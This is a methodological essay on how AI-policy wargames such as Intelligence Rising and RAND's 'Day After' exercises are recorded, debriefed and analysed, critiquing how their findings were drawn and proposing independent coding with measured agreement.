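The standard evidence that debriefs work comes from two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many earlier ones. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, with a total sample size of 2,136. They included only debriefs in which participants actively reflected on specific events in order to learn, using more than one source of information. The studies compared performance after a debrief with that of a control group or with the same people's earlier performance. On average, debriefing improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations (a measure of how much results typically vary), or by 0.54 without three studies that had unusually large effects.

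Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report that debriefs improve performance by about 25 percent, a figure other authors often repeat. All of their percentages are consistent with a conversion into percentile ranks, under which the average debriefed team would do better than about 75 percent of teams without a debrief, instead of the 50 percent expected by chance. This is a substantial effect for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average, but it doesn't mean that debriefed teams saved 25 percent more patients or made 25 percent fewer mistakes.

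Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a slightly larger effect, 0.79. They included more kinds of outcome. These ranged from attitudes such as confidence and satisfaction to knowledge, teamwork and task performance, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies.

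These results are less certain than the averages make them look. Many of the studies in the 2013 analysis didn't assign people to groups at random. Effects were also nearly twice as large when someone rated performance (1.07) as when it was measured objectively (0.58). Almost everything in an AI game is a matter of judgment, so the lower figure is the safer guide.

The two analyses also disagree about who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a much larger effect with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), though only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, on the child welfare summary's account, found that team reviews focused on team performance work better when the team leads them. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) compared the two formats with 40 operating-room teams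 in simulated crises. Performance improved after both, with no significant difference between them. So an institute that worries about its facilitator's influence on the debrief could let the teams run part of it themselves, probably without losing much.

The evidence on records is also mixed. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs with and without video or similar aids, while Keiser and Arthur found that objective records made reviews more effective overall. An analyst would want records to make players' accounts of events more accurate, but neither result shows whether they do.

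The studies measure whether participants perform better afterwards, which doesn't show that the lessons they draw are true. In an operating-room simulation the two are closely connected, because doctors know a lot about how patients respond to treatment and can build this into the exercise. In an AI game, the world responds however the designers and the facilitator think it would. A team that plays the shutdown scenario twice, with a debrief in between, might do much better the second time because it has learned that this facilitator rewards early shutdowns. A meta-analysis would count this improvement as a success, even though it isn't evidence about real data centers. Most AI games don't even measure improvement, since players usually leave after one run.

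There is also little evidence from real emergencies. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* reports no known systematic research on what after-action reviews achieve in preparing for public health emergencies. It describes a benefit as reasonable to expect, based on studies from other fields, including the 2013 meta-analysis. Preparing for an AI crisis would probably be more like preparing for a public health emergency than working in an operating room, because both kinds of emergency are rare, involve many agencies and can't be repeated under controlled conditions.

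### Surveys before and after play

To find out whether a game changed players' minds, organizers can ask them the same questions before and after it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where Intelligence Rising began, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that it evaluates the game through participant surveys before and after play, observation during play, and assessments by the facilitator. It also says that publications will follow "shortly". In a preprint of their paper on the game, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) described an evaluation of participants by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, but no published version could be found as of October 2026. Claims that the game changes how decision-makers think about AI therefore still lack the evidence that was meant to support them.

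The closest published figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in which 89 people answered the same anonymous questions before and after an ordinary public event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. These are modest changes in an audience that was already very worried. The survey can't show how long they lasted, or how much of the increase came from people sensing which answer the event invited. A game might have a larger effect because players take part in the crisis, but that is a guess without published figures.

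One aim of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of AI risk, so even a large rise in players' estimates of that risk after play would show that the game had worked, not that the risk is higher. A well-made game about a very unlikely event could presumably raise players' estimates of it too.

Researchers studying other risks have used a similar design. *VigiFlood* (2020) describes a French game in which residents set the flood warning level to learn how hard it is to get right. The researchers turned the game into an online questionnaire to reach more people. They asked about awareness of the risk, personal responsibility and intended behavior before and after the game. They also asked whether people found the game interesting and useful. Separating these questions is sensible because players can enjoy a game without changing their minds.

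An AI game could add a comparison group that reads the same scenario and discusses it for two hours without playing roles. If both groups became equally worried, the scenario would account for the change and the play would add little. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the change lasted. The institute could also include questions with checkable answers, such as which agency has the legal power to close a data center. More correct answers after the game would show that players had learned something about the world, whereas a higher estimate of the risk shows only that they changed their minds.

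## Transcripts, digital logs and AI analysis of game records

A scribe can follow only one conversation at a time, and players questioned afterwards may misremember what they said. Microphones and software can record far more, and AI models can summarise the recordings within minutes. A fuller record makes it easier to trace a finding back to a moment of play. These tools also introduce new errors, some of which are hard to spot because the finished text is fluent.

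### Turning speech into text

In May 2026 HMGCC Co-Creation, a British defence and security partnership, asked companies and researchers to build a system that transcribes wargames during play. Its call, *Automated audio capture and transcription for Defence wargaming* (2026), offered up to £60,000 for a 12-week project. At present, large teams of trained people write down different conversations in parallel, often producing fragments that somebody has to clean up and reconcile before analysis can start.

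Speech in wargames is hard to transcribe. In the call's example, two teams of 20 plan in separate rooms, 20 observers comment on their decisions, and small groups split off to discuss options. The system has to record for 12 hours and handle 60 players, with 18 people speaking at once. It has to label each speaker with a role, such as "blue team leader", and give a confidence level for both the words and the speaker. Reviewers must be able to correct the text during play. Because the games involve secret information, the system has to work without wireless or cloud connections.

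The call sets no maximum error rate. The partnership asks for "near-perfect" accuracy and "clear improvement over current manual baselines" in its answers to bidders, *Clarification Q&A in response to the call for proposals* (2026). But it has no past recordings with transcripts to offer for testing, so bidders must promise to improve on a baseline they can't examine.

Engineers usually measure transcription accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. At 150 words a minute, a two-hour conversation has about 18,000 words, so an error rate of 5 percent means about 900 mistakes. Most are harmless, but suppose the software turns "We can't tell which ones are clean" into "We can tell which ones are clean". This would make it seem that the Homeland Security secretary in the invented shutdown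 run knows which machines are infected, yet the word error rate counts it the same as a missing "um". HMGCC Co-Creation treats word error rates only as supporting evidence and gives more weight to whether analysts can rely on the transcripts, which seems right.

The word error rate also doesn't measure whether the software identified the right speaker. If an adviser on the US team says "disconnect all of them" and the software attributes the remark to the president, the transcript records a suggestion as an order. Such mistakes are likely when people talk over each other, walk between rooms or hand over command partway through, and the partnership tells bidders to expect all of these. The institute could catch the mistake in this example by comparing the transcript with the team's order form.

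Listening again to the minutes around each important decision would catch many of the other errors, as long as the recording still exists. HMGCC Co-Creation requires the raw audio to be securely deleted after a set period, though the transcripts may be kept longer. The system must export both the raw and edited transcripts, but a history of who corrected which line, and when, is "strongly desirable" rather than required. An outsider could therefore see that a line had changed, but not necessarily who changed it or, once the audio was gone, whether the change was right.

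### What a digital log leaves out

Typed orders and chat messages need no transcription, and each has exact wording, a sender and a time. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a game about a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard in which the adversary was partly an AI system. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours of crisis, and the organizers recorded everything the human and AI players produced.

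Such a log can record one side more fully than the other. An AI player typically produces text, so its output is easy to save. A human team submits an order after a discussion, and the discussion is lost unless somebody also records the room. An analyst who has only the humans' submitted orders could think they considered fewer options than the AI did.

The times in a log can mislead too. If the US team settles on a shutdown at 2:12 but types the order at 2:20, the log will show 2:20. An intelligence briefing at 2:16 then looks like the reason for a decision the team had already made. Asking a scribe to note when the team agreed would solve this.

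### Global 21

The US Naval War College used simulation logs and AI analysis together in Global 21, a game it ran to support the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Over 700 people took part, and play ran 20 hours a day for nine days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (2026), in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe it as the largest and most sophisticated wargame in the college's history. They call their AI tools, which are language models and an analysis system, "super intelligence", though the term usually means AI far beyond human ability. Most of the article is about what these tools still do badly.

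For the first time in a major game, the college used Virtual Wizard, a set of simulations that helped adjudicators work out which ships each side could find and track. The software also stored data for later analysis. But such simulations need exact positions, courses, speeds and missile counts, while the college's games usually study much higher-level decisions. So a few players served as "Battle Watch" officers, who followed the fighting minute by minute and made the small tactical decisions within the orders the teams had already submitted.

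Analysts had to separate what the commanders and their staffs had decided from what the Battle Watch had decided for them, so several worked alongside the adjudicators. Someone with only the simulation data could easily credit an admiral with a choice the admiral never made. The same could happen in an AI game. If the US team orders "all data centers" offline and a computer model requires a shutdown sequence, somebody on the staff will pick one, and the log will contain a plan the team never discussed.

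Compton and colleagues also warn that the software can start to determine how the game is run. Designers may be tempted to set the length of a turn by the time a model needs, or players' decisions may have to be translated into a format it accepts. When decisions are translated, the log contains the translation, so analysts should also keep the original orders.

The college tried the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, for its analysis. During the game, analysts uploaded several streams of game data, and MAGE helped identify findings relevant to the game's objectives and research questions. The analysts kept these findings separate from their own and then compared the two sets. They also used several language models on the college's gaming network.

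The results were mixed at best. The AI tools struggled to identify which decisions mattered for the wider operation, to combine information from different sources and types of data, and to separate important developments from noise. The authors point out that the most important observations in a wargame are often hidden in the details. They conclude that the tools are getting better but can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The simulations and the AI didn't save labor either, since both required more staff and specialists, as well as more computing power and space. The authors therefore see the technology as a fundamental change to how an organization designs, staffs and analyzes games.

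This verdict may not apply everywhere. Two of the three authors had expressed doubts a year earlier, when *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) denied that more technology necessarily makes analysis more rigorous. Still, they ran the experiment and saw the output, which few other commentators have done. A bigger limitation is that they tested the tools available on a secure military network, and these may be weaker than the best commercial models. MAGE also had only the data that people uploaded, while the analysts could draw on what they had seen themselves. Some of MAGE's failures may therefore come from missing data, which a better model wouldn't fix.

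The comparison is worth copying. Keeping the two lists apart matters because analysts who read an AI system's findings first would probably look for evidence to support them. A smaller institute could publish how many findings appeared on both lists, how many on only one, and how many in each group held up when checked against the records. Agreement alone proves little, because a faulty transcript can lead people and software to the same wrong conclusion.

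### Checking an AI model's coding

ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025), a talk at a military training conference, suggests that language models could summarize a game in real time, extract its key moments and decisions, and help write the data collection plan. Some of this is coding, which means labeling passages so that analysts can find and count them. An institute can test how well a model codes before relying on it.

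Suppose the invented institute has 200 remarks from the US team's discussion. A human analyst marks 20 of them as "gives uncertainty about the attacker as a reason". A language model using the same definition also marks 20, but only 10 of them are the same remarks. The two agree on these 10 and on the 170 that neither marked, so they agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 percent. The model still missed half of the remarks that the analyst marked, and a model that never used the label would also agree with the analyst 90 percent of the time.

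Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Each coder marked 10 percent of the remarks. If they had chosen remarks at random, they would both have marked the same remark 1 percent of the time and both left it unmarked 81 percent of the time, for 82 percent agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the model that never used the label would get 0.

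Whether 0.44 is acceptable depends on how closely two people agree. The institute should have a second analyst code the same remarks without seeing the first set. If the two people also reach only 0.45, the definition is probably too vague, and replacing the model won't help. If they reach 0.85, the model isn't ready. The institute should repeat the test on a sample from each run, because results could be much worse when players use more jargon or talk over each other more. It should also use uncorrected transcripts, since a model that does well on clean text may do badly when remarks are attributed to the wrong speakers.

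### Summaries that drop dissent

A summary can easily omit an objection that nobody took up. Suppose four players on the US team spend eight minutes working out how to disconnect the data centers. The fifth says, "I don't think we have the legal power to do this," and nobody answers. A one-paragraph AI summary may well include only the team's agreement to disconnect the data centers to contain the attack. That matches the order form but leaves out what may be the most useful remark of the session.

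Like a model, a tired scribe could leave out an objection, but rough notes look incomplete, so an analyst is more likely to ask what is missing. The analyst can ask the model to list every objection with its time and exact words, then search the transcript for each quotation, because models sometimes make quotations up. The dissent line on the order form provides another check if the player who objected signed it.

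A transcript misses some evidence, such as a look exchanged between two players or the fact that the team was about to run out of time. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), an article on a wargaming site, accepts that AI can capture notes and draft the report, but leaves it to people to keep the awkward moments and to sort "insight from artefact". An artefact here is something the game's setup produced, such as a choice made only because time was short.

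### Talking in front of a microphone

Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* mentions that the McGill professor Rex Brynen had reservations about the British call, but not what they were. One reason for caution is that players may speak less freely when they are recorded. They can see when a scribe stops writing, but a microphone keeps recording, and HMGCC Co-Creation wants it to capture background comments too. It also wants the devices to be discreet so that they don't inhibit players. Players who don't notice a microphone may be less distracted, but they may also say things they wouldn't want anyone to keep. Organizers should at least tell them where the microphones are and who will read the transcript.

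The partnership protects players by replacing their names with their roles. This protects them much less in a small game, where only one person plays the Homeland Security secretary.

Organizers don't have to record everything. HMGCC Co-Creation allowed no recording or AI notetakers on its briefing call for bidders, and promised a written list of questions and answers instead. An AI game could record the teams' discussions but turn the microphones off for the debrief, when players are more likely to talk about what their real employers would do. An anonymous questionnaire could ask whether the microphones made anyone hold back. The answers would probably understate the effect, because some people who held back won't admit it.

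### Fictional events without their label

*A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (Eurasia Review, 2026) argues that AI tools create new ways for a fictional event to be mistaken for a real one. It cites a false alarm on November 9, 1979, when someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. American air-defense aircraft took off in response to the supposed missile attack, but checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes and the aircraft turned back.

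The article describes a hypothetical exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarizes the strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The words "exercise only" drop out along the way, so an officer has three documents that agree, all based on one invented event. The article also cites two recent exercises, one of which tested AI planning tools. Neither exercise's announcement reported an AI-caused breach of this kind.

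A real case from outside wargaming makes the middle steps of the article's example more believable. CNN reported that in the spring of 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The analyst who consulted the chatbot had used AI again to put the answer into the format of a standard intelligence report, which officials trust. The error was discovered only shortly before the operation. The format hid where the claim came from, as it would in the article's example.

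A policy institute's game notes could also mislead people. Suppose its summary of the shutdown run says, "AI agents cut the power in several cities, and the government disconnected the data centers." A year later, somebody asks an AI assistant for past incidents involving AI agents, and the assistant returns this sentence without the title page that identifies the event as a game. ITEC proposes building archives of past wargames for AI tools to search, which would be useful but would make this kind of mistake more likely.

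Eurasia Review recommends marking the origin of fictional events in a way that survives summaries, exports and searches. A warning at the top of a document isn't enough, since software often retrieves a single paragraph. It is safer to write "the players on the US team ordered" in every sentence that needs it, and to add a field to each log entry that marks it as a game event. A few extra words add almost no work to a tabletop exercise, though the article raises the possible objection that too many controls make exercises slow and artificial.

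The article also suggests removing a label on purpose to see what happens. Before its first run, the institute could try a simpler version by having an AI model summarize the scenario, then summarize each summary in turn until there are five. If the fifth no longer mentions a game, the labels need to be stronger.

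## How notes became findings in two series of AI games

The published accounts of Intelligence Rising and RAND's "Day After" exercises both explain how the findings were drawn from play. Neither includes the notes, so readers can follow the method but can't repeat it. They have to judge each finding from its wording and from whatever they can learn about the game's rules and script.

### Intelligence Rising: forms, memories and sticky notes

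Gruetzemacher and colleagues encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, and mention no notetaker. On the form, facilitators entered the date, the place, the group and any changes to the format, and recounted the game in four stages, from early to end. They also ranked how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements between states or companies, military threats, espionage, and competition for researchers.

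They filled in 17 forms for 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client on similar topics. The researchers don't say how many games had both, but roughly 15 or more had neither, and everything they report about those games depends on memory. The analysis came after the last game in July 2024, so the oldest memories were almost four years old.

The published list shows a single facilitator at 33 of the 43 games, so for those only one of the three could recall what happened, and the other two couldn't correct mistakes. Facilitators also found it harder to keep track of events in online games, where players used parallel video chats and private messages.

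The analysis was a structured elicitation, which means getting experts to state their judgments in a fixed series of steps. Alexander Saeri, the only one of the four authors who hadn't facilitated, led it:

1. Saeri gave each facilitator a "refresher document" containing the forms from that person's own games.
2. The three facilitators agreed on three questions. They asked what decision-makers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviors kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views.
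3. Each facilitator wrote a list of answers alone.
4. In a joint session, they looked at all the answers as virtual sticky notes on an online whiteboard and sorted them into clusters.
5. They named the clusters and added further observations as they talked.

This produced five insights for decision-makers, twelve clusters of recurring features, and eight clusters of changed views.

Writing the lists separately was a sensible precaution, for the same reason that players should write down their answers before a debrief. But the lists weren't independent. The paper acknowledges that the facilitators had designed the game together and had been swapping lessons for years. It also prints only the finished clusters, so readers can't tell an insight that all three facilitators had listed from one that a single facilitator listed and the others accepted in discussion. Printing the three original lists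 would have shown the difference and taken a page or two.

The rankings of the eleven themes would also have been useful, because facilitators made them for each game, but the article omits them and names only four of the themes. According to one cluster, military power seldom matters much before the endgame, and 17 rankings of military threats could have supported or weakened that claim. The sample would still have been uneven, since facilitators are probably more likely to write up games that were exciting or that ended early enough to leave time for writing.

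Even a little published data, such as the list of games, helps readers check a report. According to the text, groups that already knew each other played 38 games, 22 of them paid and 17 free, which adds up to 39. The list shows that one of the 22 paid games took place at a conference, so it doesn't belong among the 38. An outsider with the list can find and correct this harmless error in ten minutes, but nobody can check a statement about what happened "in most games" that way.

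### Questions that play can't answer

What decision-makers need to hear about AI depends on both what is true about AI and what matters most, and neither can be learned from watching people play. The text under the five insights reflects this, since only the last two, about governments lagging behind and the difficulty of cooperation, draw heavily on play. For the claims that AI poses many large-scale risks and that it can destabilize society even before it reaches its most advanced form, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite other research and describe no event from a game. For the claim that a few companies hold most of the power over AI, they mainly discuss talent at DeepMind and the market for Nvidia's chips.

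The insights may still be right, and the authors know the field well. But they asked people who had thought about AI for years for their views on AI in general, and called the answers lessons from 43 games. The claim about concentrated power can be checked against the chip market, but no number of games would settle it.

A game is much better suited to the question about recurring behavior than to the question of how the three facilitators' own views changed. The best evidence for that change would be a record of what they believed in 2020, and the paper cites none.

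### RAND: three headings chosen in advance

RAND's records are better in one important way. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes dedicated notetakers, who wrote while somebody else led the discussion. They concentrated on what the exercises were meant to bring out: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. They also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so the notes include some of their own conclusions alongside what players said.

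Afterwards, RAND analysts who had watched the runs sorted the notes under the same three headings. They counted something as a key issue if it seemed critical to the players' decisions. The final report contains seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. It doesn't state how many analysts sorted the notes or whether they worked separately.

Choosing the headings before play makes the runs easier to compare and gives policymakers a list they can act on. But remarks that don't fit a heading are likely to be lost. For example, a player's remark that the government should do less, or that the scenario couldn't happen, doesn't fit under issues, capabilities or playbooks.

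Some findings may also come from the headings. Smith and colleagues write that players' assessments and recommended responses "consistently hinged on the judgments" they made about several key issues. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same sentence as its first takeaway, though its exercises had different players and were about an AI-generated virus, not a cyberattack. RAND acknowledges that reports in the series share some material, such as introductions and descriptions of the exercises. The reports present this sentence as a result of play, but it would be true of nearly any group asked to advise a president.

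Smith and colleagues publish a table of who played in each run, which is more than many organizers offer. It would be more useful if they also gave run numbers with their findings. The authors often say how many of the four runs something came up in, but never which ones. For example, two groups discussed how the public would react, but readers can't tell whether these included the run made up entirely of current and former officials or the run with only one such player.

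A similar problem arises because Smith and colleagues don't list the small changes to the scenario between runs or print the courses of action that the fictional staff presented to the players. If a topic came up in only two runs, that may be because two groups cared about it or because their briefings mentioned it.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven two-hour runs of another scenario, played between June 2025 and April 2026. In it, China uses an information campaign to exploit Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's senior advisers. Notetakers used a standardized template, and the researchers then looked for themes that recurred across the games.

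A template makes gaps easier to see. If seven notetakers fill in the same boxes and one leaves the box on allies empty, that group probably didn't discuss allies. In free-form notes, the same gap might only mean that the notetaker was busy. But a template can't make up for poor categories. If its boxes cover only issues, capabilities and playbooks, the notetakers will more consistently miss whatever falls outside them.

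### Did the players say it?

For any finding from these games, a reader can ask whether it describes something the players said or did, and whether the scenario left them much choice.

Smith and colleagues put rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks at the top of the three capabilities that "emerged as priorities for participants". The detailed part of their report is more cautious. In it, players said it would be important to understand the AI system and valuable to capture and study versions of a model. The authors write that this "implied the need" for the United States to be able to assess AI models quickly. Some players also discussed what form this capability might take, such as a partnership with AI companies.

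So the players wanted to understand the AI, and some of them talked about how. The analysts turned this into a national capability. The paper describes no vote or ranking by the players, so calling it a priority seems to have been the analysts' decision too. The players might well have agreed if asked, but an official who reads only the opening pages will think they did agree.

The recommendation to invest in attribution (working out who is behind an attack) has better support. Smith and colleagues report that several players across all four runs suggested it themselves.

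In its summary of the Societal Warfare games, RAND reports that "players found" hostile propaganda works because the people it targets already distrust the government and AI companies. Players couldn't have found this out in a two-hour discussion, because they had no population to persuade and the campaign's success was part of the scenario. Some players probably believed this explanation, so "players thought" would have been accurate. Researchers who study propaganda could say whether the explanation is right.

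Another takeaway from the same games is that attribution of such campaigns "is slow". The sentence below it describes players who struggled to decide who was responsible in time for the answer to be useful. They had two hours, no intelligence agency to consult, and a scenario that deliberately blurred protest, foreign influence and sabotage. Attribution may be slow for real agencies too, but the players' difficulty is weak evidence of that.

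Gruetzemacher and colleagues usually make clear that players were portraying a country. In their table of recurring features, however, they write that "China acts relatively rationally and consistently to reduce" existential risk. "China" here refers to a few players in each game. The players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and none of the games with a reported location took place in China. The researchers also found that players were much more comfortable in Western roles. The finding therefore describes how mostly Western players, many of them already interested in AI risk, imagine a Chinese government. China's regulations are better evidence of how its real government behaves.

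### Did the scenario force it?

The first takeaway in the RAND report is that attribution "emerged as a key analytical need". The players said that attribution mattered, but the scenario made this almost inevitable. In turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, they are not told who is behind the attack. In the published outline, the first decision listed for that turn is how to respond when nobody knows whom to blame, and the players are invited to consider who did it.

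The players' more interesting contribution was a conflict between two responses to the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once. Nothing in the published outline leads players to this conflict, which gives planners a concrete reason to care about attribution, because a wrong guess could turn a necessary partner into an enemy.

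RAND's other scenarios allow a rough comparison. The virus scenario starts from an accidental release. Shenk and colleagues' summary lists key issues such as whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups, and when to threaten retaliation, but it doesn't list attribution. In the Societal Warfare games, where it was again unclear who was responsible, attribution reappears in both the takeaways and the recommendations. Smith and colleagues plan to combine the results of different scenarios to find issues that recur. Before doing so, they should count how many of the scenarios leave it unclear who was responsible.

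Some other requests by players in Robot Insurgency depended less on the script:

| What players wanted | Who raised it | What the script had already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| To understand a rogue AI's motives | Players, in turn 2 | An AI that has no known motives and doesn't communicate |
| A back channel to China about rogue AI | Players in all four runs | A threat to every country at the same time |
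| Secure communications | Players in one run | AI agents spreading through the world's computer systems |
| Plans for informing and guiding the public | Players in two runs | Deaths in Los Angeles and hijacked robots and drones |

When an AI doesn't communicate, players almost automatically want to understand its motives. The request for secure communications took more thought. One group realized that agents able to take over factories would probably have compromised the phone and data networks too, so the government couldn't rely on those networks to organize its response. The players disagreed about how to guide the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The script may have raised this subject, but it probably didn't supply both sides of the argument.

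In Intelligence Rising, the pressure toward particular outcomes comes mostly from the rules. When the team playing the US government tries to nationalize an AI company, the facilitator may require an extra dice check, representing resistance in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then report that full nationalization is harder and less common in the United States than in China. They say that China generally does better at developing safe AI, largely because its companies are easier to nationalize. They also recommend that governments prepare for nationalization, and add that this will be harder in the United States.

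That is a reasonable view of American law and politics, but the designers had written it into the game as a rule before it appeared as a lesson. The forty-three games add no evidence for it, because a different rule would have produced a different result.

The finding that governments react too late reflects both the players' choices and the game's design. The authors write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The players on government teams could have acted early and mostly didn't, but the designers determined how much damage the delay did.

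Other observations depended less on the rules. Players on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams planned together at the same table for most of their turns, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. More important for the debate about AI risk, no team ever delayed releasing the game's most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns. Facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost all games, and many players already knew about AI safety.

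This is good evidence about the players, because the alternative was available and somebody pointed it out. It is weaker evidence about companies, because the game has victory conditions, a rival team is often about to release its own system, and nobody dies if the dice go badly. The claim also needs a more exact definition, since the authors write elsewhere that decisions to pause development before reaching this level often prevented catastrophe. Both can be true if some teams stopped before building the system and every team that built one released it. A line on the form for when and why any pause happened would have cleared this up. Still, a team that refused to release its AI at the last moment would have been memorable, so the facilitators' memories are probably more reliable here than on how often companies spied on each other.

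A team can't fully tell from its own games how much their design shaped the results. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND, describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both used games in the early 1950s to study what nuclear weapons would do to war and politics. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, and the social scientists held back. An official who had seen only the mathematicians' games would have drawn the opposite lesson from one who had seen only the social scientists'. The divisions differed in both players and approach, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. But more runs by either division might only have made its own result look more certain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rightly call for other teams to build and run their own AI games and compare lessons.

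### Games that surface needs

RAND's researchers have a good answer to much of this criticism. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the government probably can't deal with them mainly through laws passed in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they see planning as the useful way to prepare. They cite a 1996 essay by Edward Parson to support the view that games help when nobody yet knows how the parts of a policy problem are connected. On this view, games are meant to identify possible needs, and other methods can then establish which are real.

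If that is the purpose, hiding the attacker makes sense, because it lets RAND learn what people ask for when they don't know whom to blame. It also matters less how many groups raise an idea. Only one group thought of secure communications, but that was enough, because an engineer can now check whether the government's emergency networks would survive such an attack. The report calls itself "an initial view", acknowledges that its list of capabilities isn't exhaustive, and leaves judgments about the best policies until there have been many more runs.

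This defense applies to the claim that players asked for something, but not to the claims that the country lacks it or that it would work. For example, the players' doubts about a wide shutdown remain doubts held by informed people until somebody checks them.

Some claims for the games go well beyond identifying needs. Girven, a co-author of the Societal Warfare report, describes the exercises as putting "structured feedback" into a policy field that is still largely speculative. He compares this with feedback in cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves, and says that RAND is testing whether society can stay in control as AI speeds up. But while a thermostat gets feedback from the actual temperature of a room, RAND gets it from how experienced people respond to a scenario that RAND wrote in advance. This feedback can improve a plan, but it can't show whether anyone would stay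 in control.

Recommendations can also go beyond what the method supports. After the Societal Warfare games, RAND recommended retraining workers, controlling exports and diversifying supply chains. There are arguments for all of these, but most have little to do with what was said in seven two-hour discussions. News coverage can overstate the findings further. Axios wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but an exploratory game can't validate that alarm.

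Exploratory games also need their own test of whether they reveal anything new. RAND could give the scenario to a few analysts, ask them to list the needs it raises, and compare their list with the players'. If the analysts thought of attribution, backup systems and shutdown plans in an afternoon, the game's value would lie in the few items they missed and in the training the players received. Neither RAND nor the Intelligence Rising team describes such a comparison.

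### Coding by independent analysts

For a claim that something keeps happening, researchers who study interviews and transcripts have a stricter method. Analysts who had no part in the event code the records, using written definitions. For the invented institute's four shutdown runs, it might work like this:

1. An assistant collects the transcripts, order forms and rulings from all four runs, splits them into single remarks and actions, and numbers each one.
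2. Two analysts who neither designed nor ran the game read one run and write a codebook. This gives each label a definition, an example and a rule for doubtful cases. "Asks who attacked" could cover any remark in which a player wants to know the attacker's identity, but not questions about which machines are infected.
3. They add a second label that records whether the remark was prompted. It counts as prompted if the facilitator or a briefing had just raised the subject.
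4. Both analysts code the same run without talking to each other. They measure their agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa, discuss the differences, rewrite the unclear definitions and try again on another run.
5. Once they agree well enough, they stop changing the codebook and code all four runs from the beginning, including those they practiced on.
6. They search for cases that contradict the emerging pattern, such as a team that shut down its data centers without showing any interest in who was attacking.
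7. The institute publishes the codebook, the level of agreement and a table of labels by run. Each finding in the report carries the numbers of the remarks behind it.

Suppose the analysts find 40 remarks in which players ask who attacked, spread evenly over the four runs. They check the label for prompting and find that 34 of the remarks came just after the facilitator asked, "Who do you think did this?" Five of the other six came from a single run. The institute can then write that players discussed the attacker's identity mainly when the facilitator raised it, and that one group kept returning to it without being asked. This is much more informative than "attribution emerged as a key need", which the total of 40 alone would have seemed to support strongly.

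RAND's method includes some of these steps, since it has notes from every run and analysts sorted them afterwards. But Smith and colleagues publish no definitions or measure of agreement, and they don't separate prompted remarks from unprompted ones. The Intelligence Rising team has separate lists and an outsider in charge of the process, but it was sorting the facilitators' impressions. Independent analysts could still code the 17 forms, but they would have to remember that each form is a facilitator's account of a game that the same facilitator adjudicated.

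The amount of work depends on how much people said. RAND's four runs lasted about eight hours in total. At 150 words a minute, a full transcript would have about 72,000 words, which two analysts could probably code in a week or two. Intelligence Rising has almost 200 hours of play, or about 1.8 million words even if only one person spoke at a time. Its team would have to code a sample of games, preferably chosen at random, and would have to record them first.

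Two analysts can code the notes identically because the script left them nothing to disagree about. They would certainly agree, for example, that RAND's players cared about attribution. The label for prompting shows the influence of the facilitator's questions, but not the influence of a scenario with only one subject worth discussing. To detect that influence, the organizers have to change the scenario, as Smith and colleagues suggest for future runs. Counting also favors common remarks over clever ones, so the institute should keep a separate list of ideas that came up only once.

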